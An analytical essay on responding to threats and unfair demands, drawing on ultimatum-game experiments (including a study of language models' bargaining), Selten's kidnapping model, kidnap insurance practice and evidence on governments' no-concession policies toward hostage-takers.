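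People may not respond to poor information as Wolitzky's model predicts. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, varied what players knew in a version of the ultimatum game. With less information, proposers became less generous, roughly as one would expect of Wolitzky's claimant. But responders became more willing to accept unfair offers, whereas in the model noise leads to more rejections. If the targets of threats behave like these responders, threateners would have good reason to be vague.

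### What would count as evidence

The dispute would be easier to settle if a target changed its policy publicly and believably while similar targets kept theirs. If threats against it fell within weeks, that would mean most threateners adapt to the target's policy, as Samin expects. A slow decline over years would suggest that committed threateners were disappearing because they gained nothing when targets refused. That would also favour Samin's policy, though less clearly, since threateners' poor security or better policing could have the same effect. If the number of threats didn't change, researchers would need to find out whether the threateners had heard about the new policy.

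Threats carried out against targets with a reputation for refusing would support DiGiovanni's argument only if the threatener knew the reputation and believed it. A racketeer who threatens a shopkeeper because he wrongly expects her to pay, and then smashes her shop, is adapting to her policy but has misread it. Better evidence would be threateners who deliberately avoid learning about their targets, for instance by cutting off contact after making a demand or by sending people who have no power to change it. This behaviour could also mean that they expect targets to adapt to them, as his argument says they will.

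Researchers could test AI systems more directly by training bargaining agents separately and letting each one choose whether to inspect the other's policy before committing. If the agents learned to look and then made compatible demands, Samin's optimism would seem justified, at least for agents of that kind. If they learned not to look, that would support the symmetry argument. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, programs that could follow either standard of fairness ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on, so looking put them at a disadvantage. But those programs could not choose whether to look.

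## How people and language models answer unfair offers

Since 1982, economists have studied how people answer unfair demands, mostly with the ultimatum game. The experiments show how closely people who haven't heard of Yudkowsky's rule follow it by rejecting worse offers more often, and whether proposers take the risk of rejection into account.

### How often people reject low offers

Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first experiment, in which pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Someone who cared only about money would have accepted any positive amount.

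*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, excluding experiments with imaginary money or group decisions. Proposers offered 40.4% of the stake on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Half of the results came from games with stakes of $10 or less, and about two-thirds came from games in which most participants were economics or business students.

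The overall rejection rate is low mainly because most offers are fairly good. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. A proposer who offers these responders 20% gets less than 40% of the money on average and would do better to split it equally.

People reject offers less often when more money is at stake, but proposers hardly take advantage of this. The share they offered fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum in the meta-analysis, 0.0035% of a country's annual output per person, and the largest, 17.6%. They may be cautious because they also lose more if they are rejected.

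In some experiments, responders must state the lowest offer they will accept before they see the offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that these responders were less willing to accept than those who responded to an actual offer. Similarly, some governments promise never to pay ransoms and then pay them. However, Güth and another economist suggested that stating a minimum in advance makes people think harder about fairness, which would explain the difference between the two groups of responders even if people's resolve doesn't weaken when the offer arrives.

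### Whether an unfair offer pays

CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Proposers could offer 0% to 50% of the money in steps of 10%. Almost half of the farmers rejected offers of 30%, so a proposer who tried to keep 70% received about 36% of the money on average (0.52 × 70%), compared with 50% from an equal split.

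The table repeats this calculation for every offer. The second column shows the concession ceiling for each split.

| Proposer keeps | Ceiling | Farmers accept | Proposer's average with farmers | Students accept | Proposer's average with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 83% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 71% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 80% | 63% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
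| 90% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the farmers, a slightly unfair offer earned the proposer more on average than an even split, but a more unfair offer did not. CORE Econ also gives a lower acceptance rate for the farmers' 40% offers, 89%, but at that rate the proposer would still average 53% of the money. Half of the farmers offered exactly 40%, as they would have done if they wanted only to make money and knew their neighbours well.

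Among the students, unfair offers were profitable as long as the proposer offered something. The most profitable offer, 30%, was also the most common. But the students' acceptance rates were only 2 to 14 percentage points above the ceiling below which unfair offers stop being profitable. If 30% of students had rejected an offer of 30%, rather than the 15% who did, the proposer would have averaged 49% of the total.

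The farmers' toughness seems to have helped the responders. If we multiply the offers that proposers in each group made by the acceptance rates, the average responder got about 27% of the money among the farmers and 17% among the students. The farmers rejected about a third of all offers. The students rejected slightly more than a third, because about a fifth of the student proposers offered nothing, which nobody accepted. Among offers of more than nothing, though, the farmers rejected about 30% and the students 22%.

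The researchers also ran the game in rural Missouri, where people rejected low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers. Almost every proposer there offered half, so a group known for rejecting low offers may rarely have to do so. But the proposers came from the same communities as the responders, and they may have offered half because they thought it was right.

The wider evidence on whether proposers adapt to responders is mixed. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders behaved differently in different regions but proposers did not, which suggests that proposers follow a general idea of a decent offer. But Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, cite cross-cultural experiments in which a group's offers were related to the offer that would earn the most in that group. Proposers also tend to offer less after playing a few times. They may need experience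 to learn how little responders will accept, and someone deciding whether to threaten a stranger may not have that experience.

These acceptance curves describe groups, and few individuals seem to randomise. When experimenters ask for a decision on every possible offer, many people reject everything below some point and accept everything above it. A proposer who can't tell responders apart faces the same odds as if each one randomised. If he can tell them apart, he can make low offers to the people who will accept them, and the group's rejection rate no longer protects those people. In one experiment, people used a few cues to predict, with some success, who would reject.

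People who accept low offers also rely on other people's willingness to reject them, which leads proposers to offer more. In an experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made one offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer was 26%, compared with 43% when there was a single responder. Rejecting a low offer no longer reliably punished the proposer, so fewer people did it. A racketeer has a similar advantage if a shopkeeper's refusal only makes him move on to another shop.

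### Why people turn money down

Perhaps responders want only money and sometimes make mistakes. Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this with a standard model of noisy choice, in which people usually pick the better option but slip more often when the difference is small. If a responder is offered a share *x* of the money, she accepts with probability

*e*^(*λx*) / (*e*^(*λx*) + 1),

where a higher *λ* means fewer mistakes. An offer of nothing makes accepting and rejecting equally good, so the model has her accept it half the time. She accepts every positive offer more than half the time.

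With *λ* at 4, the formula gives acceptance rates of 60%, 69% and 77% for offers of 10%, 20% and 30%. The American students' rates were 60%, 65% and 85%, so noise could explain much of what they did. But it can't explain why they all rejected an offer of zero, or why the farmers rejected nine in ten offers of 20%. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled 11 experiments and found that people accepted offers of zero much less than half the time and rejected most low positive offers.

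They also pooled eight experiments in which responders chose in advance the smallest offer they would accept. More people chose a minimum between 25% and 50% than one below 25%. If high minimums were mistakes, zero would be the most common choice and higher ones would be steadily rarer, so most rejections seem to be deliberate.

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more generous, trustworthy or cooperative than others when they played different games. These included the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give the other. The result counts against the common explanation that people reject unfair offers because they care about fairness in general and will give up money to uphold it. From the participants' answers to questions afterwards, the researchers concluded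 that people reject unfair offers to avoid being put in an inferior position.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model. A responder in the model may dislike having less than the other player, which they call spite, and *α* measures how much. She may also ask what would happen if everyone acted as she does, and *κ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight she gives to this. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, accepting a share *y* is worth (1 − *κ*)*y* − *α*(1 − 2*y*) and rejecting it is worth nothing. Her lowest acceptable share is therefore

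*α* / (1 − *κ* + 2*α*),

provided she would offer at least that much herself. With *α* at 0.5 and *κ* at zero, she rejects anything below 25%. Raising *κ* to 0.4 raises her minimum to about 31%. If *α* is zero, she accepts every positive offer, however moral she is. Spite is thus necessary for rejecting a positive offer in this model, and morality only strengthens its effect.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the model includes. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe leave out reciprocity, the wish to repay unkind treatment, so in their model only spite could make anyone reject money. "Spite" also sounds harsher than they mean, since a person who merely hates having less than the other person would count as spiteful.

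They then used data on 96 people from an earlier experiment to estimate how common each kind of person is. About 29% would give away nearly 40% in the dictator game and reject some positive offers. Another 38% would give nothing and also reject some offers. The remaining third would accept any offer. If both generous and ungenerous people reject offers, that would help explain why the 2012 study found no link between rejecting and generosity. But the model predicts that the smallest offer people will accept averages about 3% of the money, while an earlier study found 33%, so the model is much better at sorting people into types than at predicting the smallest offer they will accept.

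If people reject low offers because they can't stand getting less than the other person, they would reject them even if doing so influenced nobody. Saying in advance that they will reject such offers then counts as a warning under the plain test, rather than a threat.

Akdeniz and van Veelen propose that commitment explains how such a disposition could have evolved even though rejecting always costs money. If proposers can sometimes tell who will reject a low offer, they offer those people more, which can make up for the money lost by rejecting. In their simulations, proposers learn the lowest offer a responder will accept with a fixed probability. When they never learn it, these minimums stay low. As the probability rises, the minimums rise, and then so do the offers to people whose minimums the proposers don't know.

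A strict refuser gains from a reputation for refusing in much the same way. But the simulations take the probability of being recognised as given, and responders who would accept low offers would rather hide it. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that proposers find it easier to commit than responders do, which may be why people don't demand more than half.

Commitment is also consistent with experiments in which how often people rejected offers depended on whether a person or a computer chose the offer, and on what else the proposer could have offered. People seem to care whether someone is responsible for a bad offer, much as Samin's driver should treat a real boulder differently from a person imitating a boulder.

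### Language models in both roles

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six language models play both roles with imaginary sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model sometimes played for itself and sometimes advised a person, and its opponent was a person or another AI. The researchers repeated each combination at least 50 times and threw out incomplete or inconsistent answers.

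Each model was asked for the lowest share it would accept, or would advise a person to accept. The models did not accept or reject particular offers, so there are no rejection rates to compare with people's.

| Model | Lowest acceptable share, on average | Share offered as proposer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 10% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 | 12% | 23% |
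| DeepSeek R1 (32 billion parameters) | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 36% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 62% |

A proposer could profit by making unfair offers to nearly all of these models. One who knew that GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer could keep more than 99% of the money. Even Mistral 7B, the toughest, would on average let the proposer keep slightly more than half. A fixed minimum is also a cruder policy than graded refusal, because the proposer can lower the offer to that minimum without risking refusal.

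As proposers, all six offered more on average than they would have demanded as responders. Many of the explanations they gave treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person playing against an AI for $10 to keep $1 and give away $9. The models were anticipating rejection, but they were bad at judging how likely it was. (The paper warns that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its offer.)

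GPT-5 mini erred in the other direction. When it advised a person playing against another person for $10, it suggested offering about 3.5%. It reasoned in one answer that a rational responder would accept any positive amount. Every Kenyan farmer and 40% of the students rejected offers of 10%.

Araujo and Uhlig calculated the models' losses by assuming that people reject anything below 25% and that an AI rejects anything below the model's own average minimum. On these assumptions, GPT-5 mini gave up about 8% of what it could have earned when it played for itself against another AI, about 60% when it played for itself against a person, and 92% when it advised one person playing against another. The 25% cutoff is strict, since some of the students accepted 10%.

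The same model could also behave very differently across settings. Llama 3.3 offered more than 90% of $10 to another AI when it played for itself, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Most of the models offered smaller shares when the sum was larger. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful made some of them too generous, but they did not test this. Except for GPT-5 mini, the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may play better.

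### Losing a gain and suffering a harm

A responder who rejects an offer ends up with what she had before the game, but a shopkeeper who refuses to pay a racketeer may lose her shop. Rejecting a low offer also hurts the other side more for each dollar given up. Someone who rejects $10 out of $100 costs the proposer $90, or $9 for every dollar she gives up. If the racketeer is sure to carry out his threat, refusing leaves the shopkeeper $40 worse off than paying and leaves him $12 worse off, or 30 cents for every dollar she loses.

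| Refusal | Cost to the refuser | Cost to the other side | Cost to the other side per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting 10% of $100 | $10 | $90 | $9.00 |
| Rejecting 30% of $100 | $30 | $70 | $2.33 |
| Rejecting 40% of $100 | $40 | $60 | $1.50 |
| Refusing the racketeer | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |

People in the experiments rejected offers less often when rejecting took less from the proposer for each dollar they gave up. At $1.50 per dollar, 4% of the Kenyan farmers and 10% of the students rejected, and at an equal split, which is $1 per dollar, nobody did. Extending the trend to 30 cents would suggest that hardly anyone refuses a racketeer who is certain to carry out the threat. But the trend may not hold that far, because people may get much angrier at someone who threatens them for money than at a stingy proposer.

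Deterring threats also takes more refusals than deterring unfair offers. A group of responders can make a 90:10 split unprofitable by rejecting it a little more than four times in nine. Shopkeepers have to refuse the racketeer more than five times in six, nearly twice as often, and they lose far more each time they refuse.

The proposer in the ultimatum game also has to make an offer, so if he expects a low one to be rejected, he makes a higher one. A racketeer who expects a refusal can decide not to make a threat at all. The game can therefore show that people moderate their demands when others refuse, but it can't show how many threats refusal prevents. Few of its players resemble the committed threatener, who would keep offering the Kenyan farmers 10% however often they rejected it.

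## What the record of kidnapping and hostage-taking shows

Kidnapping provides more direct evidence than the ultimatum game of how many threats a policy prevents. Families and governments have answered kidnappers in almost every way a target can. Families mostly bargain and pay part of the ransom demanded. Half a century ago, an economist worked out how large that part should be.

### Selten's kidnapping game

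The economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, described a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set it out in full and extended it. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, demands a ransom *D*. The family offers an amount *C*, from nothing up to the full demand. The kidnapper then either releases the hostage for that amount or kills the hostage.

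Killing gains him nothing and means a worse punishment if the police catch him. A calculating kidnapper would take whatever he could get, and a family that knew this would offer nothing. Selten gave the threat some force by assuming that the kidnapper may kill irrationally when an offer is too low. The chance that he does so is

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is the chance that he kills the hostage if the family offers nothing. Offering half the demand halves the danger, and paying in full removes it.

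Let *g* be the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back. With *L* as the family's loss if the hostage dies, its average loss is

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*)*L* + [1 − *a*(1 − *C*/*D*)](1 − *g*)*C*.

The offer that makes this as small as possible depends on the demand:

- If *D* is at most *a*/(1 + *a*) × *L*/(1 − *g*), the family should pay all of it.
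- If *D* is above *a*/(1 − *a*) × *L*/(1 − *g*), the family should offer nothing.
- In between, the best offer is *L*/(2(1 − *g*)) − (1 − *a*)*D*/(2*a*), which shrinks as the demand grows.

In this invented example, the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $900,000. The kidnapper kills the hostage half the time if the family offers nothing, and the police catch one kidnapper in four. Prison would be as bad for him as losing $400,000, or $800,000 if he had killed the hostage. Killing the hostage and getting away with it would still be as bad for him as losing $100,000.

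| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the hostage dies | Family's average loss | Kidnapper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0% | 150 | 50 |
| 400 | 400 | 0% | 300 | 200 |
| 600 | 300 | 25% | 394 | 25 |
| 800 | 200 | 38% | 431 | −72 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 45% | 446 | −138 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 50% | 450 | −188 |

The kidnapper does best by demanding 400, the most that the family will pay in full. Demanding more leaves the kidnapper worse off because each dollar then buys the family less safety. An offer of 200 covers half of a demand for 400 but only a quarter of a demand for 800.

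In the model, if both sides play well, the family pays and the hostage comes home. The family makes a partial offer only when the kidnapper has asked for too much, and he never does because he knows exactly what the family stands to lose. Real kidnappers have to guess, so they may ask for too much.

Kidnapping is profitable when *aL*/(1 + *a*) exceeds *gX*, where *X* is how much a kidnapper who has released his hostage loses by going to prison. In the example, these are 300 and 100, so to make kidnapping unprofitable the police would have to catch three kidnappers in four, or prison would have to be three times as bad. Better policing also raises the ransom in this model. If the police caught half of all kidnappers, the family would pay 600, because it would expect to get the money back half the time, but the kidnapper's average gain would fall from 200 to 100.

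Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on what happened to the hostage. Suppose the family's loss from a death is 900 if the killer escapes but 600 if the police catch him. If the police catch one kidnapper in four either way, the best demand is 367. If they catch three in four of those who kill, it falls to 300, although nobody kills in equilibrium. (Iqbal and colleagues write at one point that this change raises the demand, but their formula gives a fall.)

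Hostages are in more danger when kidnappers who release them are more likely to go to prison than kidnappers who kill them. This may happen because a freed hostage can describe the kidnapper. If the police caught three in four kidnappers who released their hostages and only one in four who killed them, the kidnapper in the example would do better to kill the hostage than to accept anything under 100.

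The family could deter the kidnapper if it could commit itself in advance to paying no more than 133. He would then at best break even, because he has a three in four chance of keeping the ransom and a one in four chance of losing 400. But once a relative is in danger, the family is as tempted to give in as a government that has promised never to yield, and it pays 400. An insurer that will also have to pay for the next kidnapping has more reason to hold out.

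### How insurers bargain

Firms and charities that send people to dangerous places can buy kidnap insurance. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, wrote in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that all of it passes through about 20 competing firms at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. When kidnappers seize an insured person, the insurer sends consultants who check that the caller holds a living hostage and then advise the family or employer.

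The family or employer usually negotiates, preferably through whoever looks poorest. Their opening offer is far below the demand, because a kidnapper who gets quick agreement concludes that he can get more. In an article for The Conversation, Shortland says that kidnappers with time to spare will keep doubling the price and judge the response.

Offers then rise in shrinking steps. Shortland (2016), in *Governing kidnap for ransom*, describes a case in which offers started at $40,000 and reached $99,814 after 16 days, when the kidnappers released the hostage. Smaller steps and unrounded sums like $99,814 suggest that the money is running out. According to *The Price of a Life*, a chapter on ransom bargaining, kidnappers let a hostage go only when they think they have extracted all they can.

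*Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019) gives two more rules. The family must never offer more money in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then repeat the threat and make it worse. The final ransom should cover the kidnappers' costs but leave no profit. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000.

The no-profit rule caps the size of the payment instead of its probability, and is close to the limit that Yudkowsky's 2013 essay sets on paying a racketeer. A practical advantage of the insurers' version is that the kidnapper recovers his expenses, so he has little reason to make an example of a hostage.

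Insurers care how much kidnappers profit because generous ransoms attract more kidnappers. Somali pirates had taken a few ships a year for decades and accepted low six-figure sums. Then, Shortland says, nervous negotiators offered millions to settle faster, and piracy grew until it threatened global trade. In Argentina in the 1970s, panicking firms paid left-wing guerrillas whatever it took to free their executives. One ransom in 1975 came to $60m, about $275m in 2018 money, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*.

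Anyone paying a ransom is tempted to pay too much, since most of the harm from overpaying falls on later victims. Insurers can't prevent this by contract, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had breached the terms. But Lloyd's can expel a firm that breaks the rules, and a firm outside the market lacks the confidential information it needs to set prices. Insured employees don't know they are covered, and confirming the cover to anyone usually cancels the policy, which stops kidnappers from picking out the insured.

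Shortland estimates that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely. When the motive is money, she puts the risk of death during negotiations at 2% with insurance and 9% without it. According to The Economist, the best negotiators can bring a ransom down to a tenth of the first demand.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Selten's formula. If a family pays a tenth of the demand and the hostage dies 2% of the time, *a* is only about 2%, so offering nothing would barely raise the risk. A family that valued a life at $5 million would then pay only about $110,000, which is at least the right order of magnitude for the case above. More likely, the first demand is an opening bid, and the kidnappers judge the offer against what they have come to expect by the end. The insurers' main achievement would then be changing that expectation.

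Insurance may not explain the whole gap between 2% and 9%. Insured victims tend to work for large organisations that keep them out of the worst areas, and they may be taken by more professional gangs. The number of kidnappings is also low partly because clients pay earlier, before anyone is taken. Shortland explains that insurers put clients in touch with security consultants, who arrange for them to use a certain hotel, guard company or toll road that benefits whoever controls the territory. In return, the local strongman leaves their staff alone, much as a racketeer leaves alone a shopkeeper who pays every month.

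The method also depends on having many similar cases and few negotiators. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, describes a workshop where 25 specialists compared the method with insurance against ransomware, in which criminals lock up or steal a company's data. The cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate or bring ransoms down, especially for stolen data, and competition kept each from putting the common interest first. The participants agreed that the kidnap protocols could not serve as a blueprint for ransomware.

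### Governments that pay and governments that refuse

The law forbids insurers to help pay groups that governments have designated as terrorists. Governments have also promised in the United Nations to make no concessions to such groups, but RUSI's *Closing the Gap* reports that some important signatories ignore this commitment because they put the hostage's life first.

The American policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers took shape in March 1973, when Palestinian gunmen held diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about it, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard this on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours. Nixon's answer became the general rule, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*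 (2018) by Brian Michael Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since 1972, mostly for RAND.

Even this policy falls well short of strict refusal. American families and employers may pay, and other governments have often made concessions for American hostages. In 1985, after hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon, Israel released more than 700 prisoners, while the United States officially gave only a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. Jenkins suspects that kidnappers abroad see these distinctions as inconsistency, and some think that successful rescues are disguised deals.

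Brandt and colleagues counted how often kidnappers won something, which gives a sense of how much the policies differ. Jenkins reports the figures.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, excluding Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

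In the later period, kidnappers won something in about one in ten American or British cases, compared with almost one in four for the countries reputed to pay. This is closer to a comparison between two probabilities of yielding than between never yielding and always yielding, although nobody chose those probabilities or decided cases at random.

Brandt and colleagues used a statistical model of event counts in which the average rate of kidnapping can jump at dates estimated from the data. For 1978–2013, they estimated that the rate rose by 26% to 57% after kidnappers won concessions, compared with the 64% to 87% for 2001–2013. They concluded that concessions raised the typical rate by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008, though these results overlap because eight of the ten countries belong to the European Union. They also concluded that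 the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase by refusing concessions.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Washington research organisation collected public reports on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. The hostages included 225 from the United States, 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain.

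Hostages' fates were strongly linked to their nationality. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of 16 hostages from continental Europe, while all four of its American hostages died. Jenkins describes a 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, which similarly found that jihadists executed 47% of American hostages and 12% of other Western ones.

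Refusal is probably not the only reason. Jihadists were at war with the United States and wanted to kill Americans for their own purposes. Britain fought in the same wars, and jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while non-jihadist groups killed 6%. But the West Point researchers noted that jihadists released French hostages far more often, though they are also hostile to France.

After a failed attempt in 2010 to rescue Michel Germaneau, a French aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, President Sarkozy resolved to pay less and rescue more. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's records came after that raid. New America blames the policy for the increase, but five of the twelve deaths involved rescue attempts or reprisals for raids that France had tried or threatened. France also went on paying at times, including to the Islamic State in 2014. The change shows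 that getting tough while groups already hold hostages can be dangerous, but France only partly followed the new policy, so its record is a poor test of whether such a policy deters kidnapping.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. New America compares nationalities with each other, while Brandt and colleagues track the rate of kidnapping over time after concessions. Both could be right if kidnappers grab whichever foreigner they can and learn the nationality afterwards, as Jenkins and the West Point researchers think they often do. In some countries, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the hostages on. A ransom for a French engineer then makes every foreigner in the area a better target, including Americans. Kidnappings would rise after concessions, but citizens of countries that pay would be taken about as often as citizens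 of countries that refuse.

In that case, other countries get some of the benefit when a government refuses to pay, but all of the harm falls on its own citizens, who die more often. Governments that pay continue to fund the kidnappers. Lloyd's solves the same problem by expelling members, but governments have no comparable sanction.

Counting victims by nationality also ignores how many people from each country were in the area. Suppose 10,000 Americans and 2,000 French people work in a region, and kidnappers take 20 Americans and 5 French people. Four times as many Americans are hostages, but each French worker is more likely to be kidnapped. Nobody has good figures for how many citizens of each country were in Iraq, Syria or the Sahara in a given year, and there may be many Americans in these places for reasons that also make them targets.

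The study by Brandt and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that kidnappings could rise after concessions without the concessions causing the rise. A kidnapping group that is growing will probably both take more hostages and win more concessions. Jenkins points out that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find. The change-point method allows for sudden shifts in the kidnapping rate but can't identify what caused them.

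Sources differ even on how many Americans were kidnapped. The University of Maryland database that Jenkins uses lists 94 for 2000–2016, while New America lists 225 for nearly the same years. New America includes victims of pirates, and it relies on press reports that contain little information about who paid what.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody records a kidnapping that a policy prevented. A government has to estimate how many there would have been without the policy, and the numbers are small. The Maryland database averages about eight kidnapped Americans a year, with a range of one to 19. If a policy cut the average from eight to six, and chance were the only other influence, a government would need about 27 years of data before the change and 27 after it to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. A rise of 87% would be detectable within a few years, but only if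 nothing else changed, and in those years the United States invaded two countries and several large jihadist groups appeared.

Combining the two main studies gives a rough estimate of how conceding would have affected the number of murders. Captors murdered 41 of the 225 American hostages in New America's data, or 18%, and about 4% of the hostages who were neither American nor British. If conceding had led to 87% more kidnappings, there would have been about 421 American hostages. If captors had murdered them at the 4% rate, 18 would have died, less than half the actual number. At the 18% rate, 77 would have died. Conceding would have led to fewer murders only if it had brought the murder rate below about 10%.

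That calculation takes the 87% at face value and counts kidnapped people and kidnapping incidents as the same thing. It also leaves out almost 200 extra kidnappings and whatever the kidnappers did with the money. Jenkins suggests measuring a ransom by the number of assault rifles it could buy. New America replies that kidnapping Westerners was only a minor source of income for the Islamic State. That is true of the Islamic State, which was unusually rich, but not necessarily of other groups.

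Jenkins takes a middle position. He finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, although he says he is unsure of this. His main example is Brazil, where the government released 15 prisoners in 1969 in return for the American ambassador. The following year guerrillas seized the Japanese consul general, then the German ambassador, whom they exchanged for the release of 40 prisoners, and then the Swiss ambassador, whom they exchanged for the release of 70.

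Refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Counting only kidnapped officials would have made the policy look successful. Laws against paying ransoms, which Italy and Colombia both tried, have had little visible effect, and Jenkins suspects that they lead people to negotiate in secret.

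### Raids, rescues and arrests

A government that won't pay ransom can still punish kidnappers. The best-known test of military retaliation is the American bombing of Libya in April 1986, which followed the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined the raid in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks. The American bombers had flown from British bases, and attacks on American and British interests rose soon after the raid, then fell back, with no lasting reduction. Terrorists may have brought forward attacks they had planned for later. The raid was a single event, so the study can't show what a reliable policy of retaliation would do.

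The same paper found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of other kinds. Protecting one kind of target can therefore have the same effect as Argentina's hard line.

Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally failed to reduce kidnapping, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. This fits Sandler and Arce's account, in which some groups gain even from failed attacks. The finding is weaker evidence about kidnappers who want money and expect to survive.

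Threatening to retaliate has also failed at least once. In 1970, Uruguayan guerrillas called the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Jenkins cites diplomatic cables in which the United States urged Uruguay to warn that it would execute prominent Tupamaro prisoners if Mitrione died. The Tupamaros killed him ten days after seizing him, though they may not have received the warning or believed it.

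Rescue attempts can punish kidnappers and recover the hostage without a payment, but New America found that the hostage died in 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists. In 2014, an American raid in Yemen led to the deaths of two hostages, the American Luke Somers and the South African Pierre Korkie. Korkie's captors had been due to free him within hours, after a payment of $200,000.

Arresting kidnappers has the best record. By the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in Brazil, which made concessions; in Uruguay, which refused them; and in Argentina, where the government refused but companies paid. All three governments had crushed the groups responsible. Brazil followed every prisoner release with mass arrests, including a reported 8,000 at the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping. Jenkins does not endorse the governments' methods, which included torture and, in Argentina, a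 campaign against the opposition as a whole. Terrorist kidnappings also ended in European countries once the police had broken up the groups, mostly within the law.

Kidnapping inside the United States is the clearest case of yielding combined with punishment. Families routinely pay, often with help from the FBI, but kidnappers are likely to end up in prison for a long time, and ransom kidnapping is uncommon. In Selten's terms, *g* and *X* are both high, so kidnapping isn't worthwhile for the kidnapper even though the family pays. The family gives up nothing to punish him, and the state would want to imprison him anyway, so he has no reason to think the threat of prison is a bluff. This combination works much less well where the state doesn't control the territory, which is where most of the kidnappings of Westerners in these studies happened.
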